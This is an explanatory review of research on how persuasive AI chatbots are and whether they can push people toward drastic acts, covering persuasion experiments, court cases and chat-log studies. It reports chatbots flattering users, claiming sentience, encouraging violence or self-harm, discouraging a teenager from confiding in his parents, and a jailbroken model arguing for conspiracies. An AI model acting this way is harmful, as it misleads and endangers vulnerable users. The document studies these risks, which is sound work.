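Suppose 10,000 people talk to a model in a trial and none of them does anything drastic. If each person's chance of a drastic act is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. More generally, if there are no cases among *n* people, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

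A trial of 10,000 people that finds no drastic acts still can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, which would be 30,000 people among 100 million users. In Google DeepMind's smaller trial, at most 421 people talked to any one model. Even if the researchers had looked for drastic acts and found none, they could have ruled out only rates above about 7 in 1,000, or 700,000 people among 100 million.

The real position is worse, because the rule holds only if the volunteers are like the users and their conversations are like real use. A volunteer paid to chat with a bot for a few minutes is quite unlike a user who has talked to it every night for a year.

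If a few cases did occur, researchers would still have to show that the model caused them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 3 to 6 cases per 10,000, they would need about 78,000 people in each group, more than fifteen times the number in the whole Google DeepMind study.

Money could in principle solve the problem of numbers, but it would still be unethical to give someone a real opportunity to do something terrible and see whether a chatbot talks them into it. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would not be defensible. Their participants risked a few dollars at most, and afterwards had to watch a video about the study and pass a quiz on what was fictitious. These protections are right, but they mean that the most serious act in the study was giving up a small bonus. Nobody knows how to convert a 3-point rise in donations into the chance that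 someone hands over their life savings or attacks a stranger.

People in a mental health crisis may be the most at risk from manipulation, but ethics committees would be least willing to let researchers manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups, companionship and romance to future work.

A harmless substitute, such as the security-rule test for employees, has to seem serious to participants without being so. This usually means deceiving them, which is an ethical problem in itself. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test persuasion on deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and models that can act on a user's behalf. She also warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

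Real use after release involves enough people for rare cases to appear. But people choose how much they use a chatbot, and those who talk to one for hours a day may have been in trouble before they started.

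## How persuasive are current models, and why?

In written conversation, the best AI models of early 2026 were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. A chat of about 15 minutes moved people's opinions on policy by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, though most of that effect was gone within a year. The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they can fit into a conversation. Knowing something about the other person helps much less.

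### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the four experiments that Clark described. The researchers preregistered them, committing to their methods before collecting data. The 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. They talked with a model or a human persuader or, in the control group, with a model that chatted about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

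In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after the conversation. All the human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten proposals themselves.

| Human persuaders | Number | Experience and preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
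| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | The best of 1,154 contestants in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, plus about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

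With the coaching tool, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by only about 1 point, which could be chance. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters with the AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI's average over three experiments. Measured the same way, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it.

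Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, in case the averages hid a few very gifted people. None of the 275 did better than the AI's average. The best was a coached debater at 9.9 points, 4 points behind. The AI also won over 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

### The donation experiment

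The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI was therefore "more than 3x" as effective according to the current version of the study, or "nearly three times" according to earlier accounts. Both figures compare increases over the control group, not total donations. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, at 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

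The AI got more people to donate, and those who donated gave larger amounts. But the researchers had given them the money, and the cause was a well-known charity, so most people had little reason to resist.

### Many claims, very quickly

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. When the researchers made some of the models match the debaters, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

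The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and models.

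It is still unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coached debaters made between four and five claims per conversation, 1.6 (54%) more than without coaching. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims must have had more effect on average. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together. Fast, long replies may leave people less time to think of objections, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the facts themselves.

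Fact-heavy conversation may also be better at changing opinions than at prompting action. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which it was less effective at getting people to take political action, so in the donation experiment they told the AI to concentrate on what each gift would achieve.

### Training, prompting, size and personalisation

An earlier project by a largely overlapping team tested many possible causes of persuasiveness at once. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted two to ten exchanges. The table shows how much each change added to a model's effect.

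| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
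| Personalisation | 0.4 |

The training method that worked used a second model, called a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Training a model to imitate the most successful earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

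The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small open model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop. This complicates setting thresholds, because someone who wants a persuasive model may not need to steal one from a leading developer or get around its safeguards.

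The prompt that asked for information did best of the eight in the experiment. Some techniques political campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. This fits the expert comparison, where human persuaders who relied on stories or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Larger models do seem to be more persuasive, though size matters less than one might expect. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones persuaded better. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The newer of two GPT-4o versions was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both of which are probably much larger. It beat the older version by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase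 in computing power. They attribute the gap to changes in training after the model had learned to predict text, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed. A developer that tests for persuasion only when it builds a bigger model could miss a jump like this.

Beyond a fairly small size, larger models are barely more persuasive in single messages. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,982 Americans, most of whom first read a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 models or by human researchers. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. No model was significantly more persuasive than the humans, and some with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4. The best-fitting curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would move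 opinions by less than 1 point more than one with 300 billion.

This is probably because the task is easy. Once a model reliably writes a coherent message that stays on topic and argues for the correct side, it has little left to improve. Size may still have helped in conversations because the model also has to answer objections and come up with further evidence, which leaves more room for improvement.

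Personalisation did surprisingly little to make messages more persuasive. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues, notes that most scholars believe microtargeting (tailoring messages to an individual or small group) works. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages from GPT-4. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), found a similar result, and *Levers* tried three ways of personalising, each of which added less than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction, but *Levers* found a much larger effect.

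These profiles were fairly thin, though. In *Levers* the model was given at most a person's initial opinion, the reasons they gave for it and nine facts such as their age and party. A long-term companion bot would have far more information, and these trials don't show what it could do with it.

### The cost in accuracy

A model that makes more claims also tends to get a larger share of them wrong. In *Levers*, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. But for the newer of two GPT-4o versions, the share fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% when the prompt told it to use information. That version was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. For conversations that combined the most persuasive settings tested, *Levers* estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of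 the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

Lying doesn't seem to make these models persuasive. When told to invent information, one model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models probably make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to come up with 25 in a few minutes.

False claims don't seem to hurt a persuader. In the expert comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt just as well informed when the claims were inaccurate. If audiences can't tell the difference, a campaign that cares only about winning has little reason to slow its model down to check facts.

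### Conspiracy beliefs

Models can be both persuasive and accurate. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed in. The model responded to the evidence each person had given. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

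Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A 20% fall would take a rating of 80 out of 100 down to 64. Most participants therefore still believed their theory afterwards, as Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reports.

In 2026 *Science*, which published the study, formally warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. Independent replication is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told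 Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

Old conspiracy theories about UFOs or the Illuminati are easy to debunk in one respect, because people have been writing rebuttals for decades. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes newer trials with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers ran the trials soon after each event, when even investigators knew little, but the chatbot could still counter the theories. It also said when there wasn't enough information to reach a conclusion.

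The same kind of conversation can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a preprint also led by Costello, a jailbroken GPT-4o argued for such theories. One participant, who had been unsure about "chemtrails" (the idea that aircraft secretly spray chemicals), finished the conversation nearly certain that they were real. The researchers then told participants that the model had deceived them, and the model corrected its false claims in a second conversation.

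### Voters

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated the candidates and then talked to a model that argued for one of them. Czarnek told *Science in Poland* that the model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, and the one arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. These effects were about four times as large as those of traditional advertising in 2016 and 2020, but Rand, another of the researchers, told *Scientific American* that the shift was "not a huge effect".

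In Canada, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the US. The biggest shift came in a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Most voters probably had less firm opinions about that measure than about Trump, which may be why they were easier to persuade.

The Canadian experiment independently supports the idea that models persuade mainly by providing information. When the researchers stopped the model from referring to facts, its effect fell by more than half. But the models' factual claims were not always accurate, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies" because models have better information about some subjects than others. If so, AI advocacy could be more accurate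 for one side of an election than for the other without anyone having planned it.

### How long the effects last

| Trial | Time since the conversation | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| *Levers*, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% of the immediate effect |
| Lin and colleagues | More than 1 month | About a third of the immediate effect |
| Costello and colleagues | 2 months | The reduction in belief was still present |
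| Expert comparison, opinions | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points of 12.9 |
| Expert comparison, donations | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The last two rows come from a follow-up in September 2026, when 2,782 people from the first three expert-comparison experiments rated the same policies again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. The AI's effect had fallen by 11 points to 1.9, leaving it a small lead of 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect which lasts for months can't just be participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that faded could have been politeness.

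The hypothetical referendum threshold was a 5-point shift in voting intention that lasts two weeks. The immediate effect in Canada was about 10 points, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, so half of it would have to last two weeks. This is quite possible, since about a third remained after more than a month, although nobody measured the effect at two weeks. The American effects were below 5 points from the start. A president whose supporters and opponents already had firm opinions would probably get results closer to the American ones.

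The decay of persuasive effects matters less to a campaign that can talk to voters again the night before the vote than to a movement seeking lasting loyalty, unless repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. These trials can't show whether they do, because they mostly measured the effect of one conversation on each subject.

### What the experiments leave out

All of these people had agreed to take part and were paid. Participants in *Levers* could leave after two exchanges for the same fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so they weren't just waiting for their money. Still, people who sign up for online surveys may be more willing than most to read 300-word replies about housing policy. Outside an experiment, a campaign would first have to get people to open the chat.

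The first part of *Levers* also used policy proposals with middling public support, chosen so that opinions could move in either direction. A person gives up nothing by moving from 45 to 58 on a transport policy, so such a shift is weak evidence of whether a model could talk them out of a religion or into breaking the law.

Participants also heard from only one persuader, with no rival model or skeptical friend to challenge its claims. In a real campaign, critics can also attack the persuader's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when participants thought it was politically biased.

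The expert comparison used only text, which favors an AI that writes 294 words per second. A canvasser at the door can also use facial expressions and tone of voice, and can see when someone is losing interest. The humans in the study couldn't paste in prepared answers and were strangers to the people they talked to, so a doctor messaging her own patient might still beat the AI. On the other hand, the experiments ended in May 2026, so they don't cover models released since then.

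### Where this falls on OpenAI's 2023 scale

The results clearly support OpenAI's old Medium level, which used a conversation with a random person as one benchmark. In the expert comparison, the AI's effect was nearly three times that of the random laypeople. A model that outperforms all 275 human persuaders in a study is presumably also above the 95th percentile, OpenAI's threshold for "clearly superhuman", although OpenAI set that threshold for its Reddit test.

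The evidence doesn't show that current models have reached High, the level of a "country-wide change agent". A model at that level would have to change opinion across a population, despite opponents' efforts, for long enough to affect what a country does. In these trials, the effect of one conversation shrank to about 2 points in ten months, and all the participants had volunteered to talk. The results don't rule out High either, because a model that talked to most voters every week might have a much larger effect.

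Current models are much further from the Critical threshold, which required a model to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Even right after the conversation, about half of the people who had opposed a policy proposal still didn't support it, and the most anyone gave up was £1.

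## Can a chatbot lead someone to take drastic action?

Chatbots have encouraged people who were planning to kill others or themselves, and some of those people went on to act. It is much harder to tell whether they would have acted without that encouragement. In the case with the fullest public record, the person had made the plan before the chatbot was involved. Two of the best-known lawsuits over other deaths had been settled or were still going on in spring 2026.

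### From signing a petition to risking a life

Participants in persuasion experiments had little reason to refuse when a model asked them to sign a petition or give up part of a small bonus. Fear, conscience, the law and what family and friends would say all hold back someone who thinks about attacking a stranger. A model that can shift 21p towards a children's charity may not be able to overcome any of these.

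The experiments could also understate the danger, since most of them tested only a single short conversation with volunteers, while some users talk to a chatbot every night for months.

The experiments also test a different skill, since their models mostly argue for a position the researchers chose, often against what the participant believes. In the cases below, the chatbots mostly seem to have agreed with ideas the users already had. A model that is poor at changing minds could therefore still be dangerous to someone already leaning towards drastic action.

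### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence and set out the facts in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

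Chail had been using Replika, an app on which people create an artificial companion. He called his companion Sarai. The dates matter a great deal:

- In early 2021, by his own account, Chail formed a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He applied for several military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family.
- On 9 November he bought the crossbow.
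- On 2 December he joined Replika.
- On 5 December he told Sarai he was an assassin and asked if she still loved him.
- On 11 December he said he would probably die. Sarai replied that she wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live.
- On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.
- On 24 December he said he would die the next day. Sarai said she would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

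Chail bought the crossbow 23 days before he joined the app, so the idea did not come from the chatbot. The judge, Hilliard, found that it did not come from mental illness either. Chail became psychotic later that year, in September at the earliest, and his psychosis then centred on a plan he already had. Hilliard also found that Chail was autistic and had mild to moderate depression.

The chatbot may still have strengthened Chail's resolve. Two psychiatrists thought this was possible, though they disagreed about whether he was psychotic. Dr Brown, who was treating him, said that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. Chail told Dr Brown that joining the chatbot, Sarai, after death had been quite a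 big motive.

But the chatbot also seems to have helped stop him. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and the judge accepted this. Without the app he might have gone to Windsor anyway, and he might not have changed his mind when he got there.

Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody and five more on licence. Chail began the sentence in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, and would move to prison once he had received the treatment he needed.

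### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI, Google and others. She said he had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot called "Dany", according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*.

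The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court then dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement also covered other families' lawsuits. Because the case was settled, no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). JURIST reports that Setzer had been struggling with his mental health, so he may have turned to the chatbot because he was already unwell. The relationship may also have made him worse.

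Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court for wrongful death, negligence and a defective product, among other claims (*Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2025). According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling them. The article described the case as ongoing in March 2026.

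These allegations come from a complaint, which gives one side's account. If the chat logs contain the replies the Raines describe, they can prove what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't show by themselves what Raine would have done without it. To judge that, a court would need to know how he was doing before he started using the chatbot, who else he talked to and whether anyone else tried to help.

The allegation about his parents is especially important because a chatbot that talks a teenager out of confiding in his family takes away some of his other sources of help, while one that merely fails to help leaves them in place.

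### A killing and a suicide

Another lawsuit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. It alleges that ChatGPT played a role in both deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the case. Seeborg decided that the overlap with a related state lawsuit against OpenAI didn't justify delaying the federal case.

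That decision was procedural. It doesn't establish whether ChatGPT influenced the man or how ill he was before he used it. The chatbot's role in the two deaths is still only an allegation.

Courts may never give a clear answer in cases like these, because a settlement ends the inquiry and even a verdict would concern only one person. More deaths have been linked to chatbots than the few that are well known. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports of at least 14 deaths linked to delusions that users developed in long conversations with chatbots. It also mentions almost 300 cases of such delusions collected by the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people harmed by chatbots. These links don't establish that chatbots caused the deaths, and neither count can be turned into a rate, because nobody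 knows how many cases went unreported.

### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at such conversations so far. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. Users volunteered their logs or relatives supplied them, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The study can therefore describe bad cases but not estimate how common they are.

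The chatbots flattered or agreed with users in more than 70% of their messages. They told users that their ideas had grand significance, and in all but one log the chatbots claimed to have feelings or be sentient. One user asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. They did worse with the 82 messages about harming others, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper gives the rate at which they encouraged violence as a third in some places and 17% in another. The lower figure may be a mistake, since it is also the rate at which they discouraged violence.

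One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first. It wrote that if he still wanted revenge after that, he should take it "with her beside you".

This clearly reads as encouragement. Another log, or possibly the same one, belonged to a user who believed they had to kill OpenAI staff and who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. But even a terrible reply doesn't prove that the chatbot caused what followed. The user had already brought up killing, and as far as the study reports, most of the 82 messages about violence didn't lead to an attack.

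### How common are the warning signs?

Two companies have published figures for their own products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users active in a given week. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, counts conversations. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

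| Warning sign | Share | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 of 800 million users |
| ChatGPT: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million of 800 million users |
| ChatGPT: possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million of 800 million users |
| Claude: severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 per 100 million conversations |
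| Claude: signs that the user had taken on a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 per 100 million conversations |
| Claude: signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 per 100 million conversations |

The total of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users comes from the Australian Psychological Society, which worked out the first two head counts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's percentages can't be compared directly because a person who has 50 conversations in a week counts once in OpenAI's figures but up to 50 times in Anthropic's.

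These figures don't measure how many people a chatbot has harmed. Among 800 million users, many would be in crisis in any given week even if ChatGPT didn't exist. Some may be safer because they talked to it.

The figures also depend on software that looks for rare signs and, like the AI judges in manipulation tests, makes mistakes. OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. In the study by Moore and colleagues, software marked 133 messages as containing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read all of them confirmed only 82.

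Anthropic's last row comes closest to measuring action, though most of what it covers is probably far from drastic. The clearest examples are people who sent messages Claude had drafted, often to their partners, and then regretted it, typically with remarks like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also found users who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets an action may never return to tell the chatbot. The analysis has a bigger gap for violence, because its first step removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. Someone planning an attack as openly as Chail did might not have been counted.

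Averages across all uses are also a poor guide to the risk from companion apps. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where fewer than 1% carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8%. A service whose users mostly talk about their personal lives could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude, even if it used the same model.

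### How agreement could become a delusion

Doctors have known for a century that people incorporate new technology into their delusions. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike such a machine, a chatbot replies to the user. In a hypothetical case, a man who suspects that his colleagues are spying on him mentions this to a chatbot.

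The chatbot treats a missing email as evidence partly because developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their view of reality. Claude most often risked such distortion by validating what the user already believed, rather than by making things up.

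**Memory.** The next evening, the man can continue where he left off. The chatbot has the email in its memory, or he pastes in the earlier conversation, and it fits a new event into the same story. A friend would remember the story too, but might tire of it or ask what became of the last theory. There is little evidence for this step, because researchers have mostly had only the logs and can't tell what would have happened without memory.

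**Isolation.** The man's wife doubts the story, so he talks to her less and to the chatbot more. Chatbots sometimes encourage this by claiming to understand someone better than other people do. In the logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages in which either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or the most attached users may both talk longer and bring up romance.

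**Escalation.** Over several weeks, the supposed spying grows from two colleagues to the whole company and then to the government. Sharma and colleagues saw this pattern in most groups of conversations with a serious risk of distorting reality. Eventually the man may feel he must defend himself. This last step, from belief to action, is the least understood. Most people with delusions never attack anyone, and neither chat logs nor user surveys can show why some do.

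Chandra and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation with a simulation. A user starts out 50% confident in each of two opposing claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round she states an opinion, picked at random according to how strongly she believes each claim. The chatbot then reports one piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability. An impartial chatbot picks its evidence at random, while a sycophantic one (one that tells users what they want to hear) picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just given, and invents it if necessary.

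Each piece of evidence is fairly weak and should multiply her odds by 1.5. If she voices the false claim and the chatbot confirms it, her belief in it rises from 50% to 60%. That makes her more likely to voice it again, and a second confirmation takes her to 69%. She passes 99% once she has received 12 more confirmations than contradictions.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never became 99% sure of the false claim with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did when the chatbot was always sycophantic. Even when one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot. The researchers cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50–70% of replies.

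Making the chatbot truthful reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped only partly. Similarly, a judge who knows that a prosecutor presents only the evidence that helps his case may still convict more often than if the prosecutor had presented everything.

Some real users have had the same trouble. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He took more of a drug on a chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks thought he had made a great mathematical discovery. Both men at some point suspected the chatbot was just agreeing with them, but their delusions continued.

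The simulation shows that a chatbot's agreement alone could make a perfectly rational person certain of something false, but it doesn't show that this happens to real people. The simulated user has no wife or doctor to talk to and treats every reply as fresh evidence. She also only forms a belief, so the simulation doesn't explain why anyone acts.

The chatbot in the simulation isn't trying to convince her of anything, and would have supported the true claim just as readily. A test of how well a model argues for an assigned position would therefore miss this danger. Developers need to measure how often a model agrees when it shouldn't, especially after hundreds of messages.

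### Which came first, the chatbot or the crisis?

People who are already in crisis may simply seek out chatbots. A man who can't sleep because he thinks his neighbours are watching him might turn to a chatbot because it's available at 4 a.m. Many people with a first episode of psychosis look up their delusional ideas on search engines early on, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, and chatbots are now replacing search engines.

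Clinical cases support both explanations. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and treated him for six weeks with limited success. He had been spending a few hours on games and social media, and only after those six weeks began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot can't have caused the original illness, though it may have made treatment harder.

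*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania followed drug use. A chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The doctors judged the chatbot to be one factor but not the main cause.

Torres's case is harder to explain this way, since he had no history of mental illness and first used the chatbot for office work. But that doesn't rule out illness, because psychosis often begins gradually, and someone's first strange conversation could be a symptom that appears before any diagnosis.

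A third possibility, which fits the evidence best, is that a person's existing problems and the chatbot's replies make each other worse. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar mechanism, in which a user's vulnerabilities interact with a model's sycophancy and false claims. This would explain why some people with no diagnosis are affected while most heavy users are not. It also fits the case of Chail, who was already in despair and had a plan when he confided in an app that answered him warmly.

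For now this is a hypothesis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the existing evidence can't show whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. *Characterizing the spiral*, another review, says that little is known about the exact mechanisms. Of the seven articles on the subject in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, six were conceptual and the other used simulated users.

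### A study that could separate the explanations

Morrin and colleagues, in *Playing with the dials of belief*, discuss AI behaviours that developers can control and that could change what people believe. They are concerned with clinical delusions and with the milder shifts in conviction that many more users report. If developers can adjust how readily a chatbot agrees with users, researchers can reduce its agreement for some users and observe the effect.

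A company could randomly give half of a large group of consenting users a version of its chatbot that agrees with them less readily and leave the others with the current one. Nobody would get a more dangerous chatbot than they already had. Researchers would compare how many people in each group developed new delusions or needed emergency care. If agreement causes harm, the group with the less agreeable version should have fewer cases. If the cases occur only because people in crisis seek out chatbots, the two groups should have about the same number.

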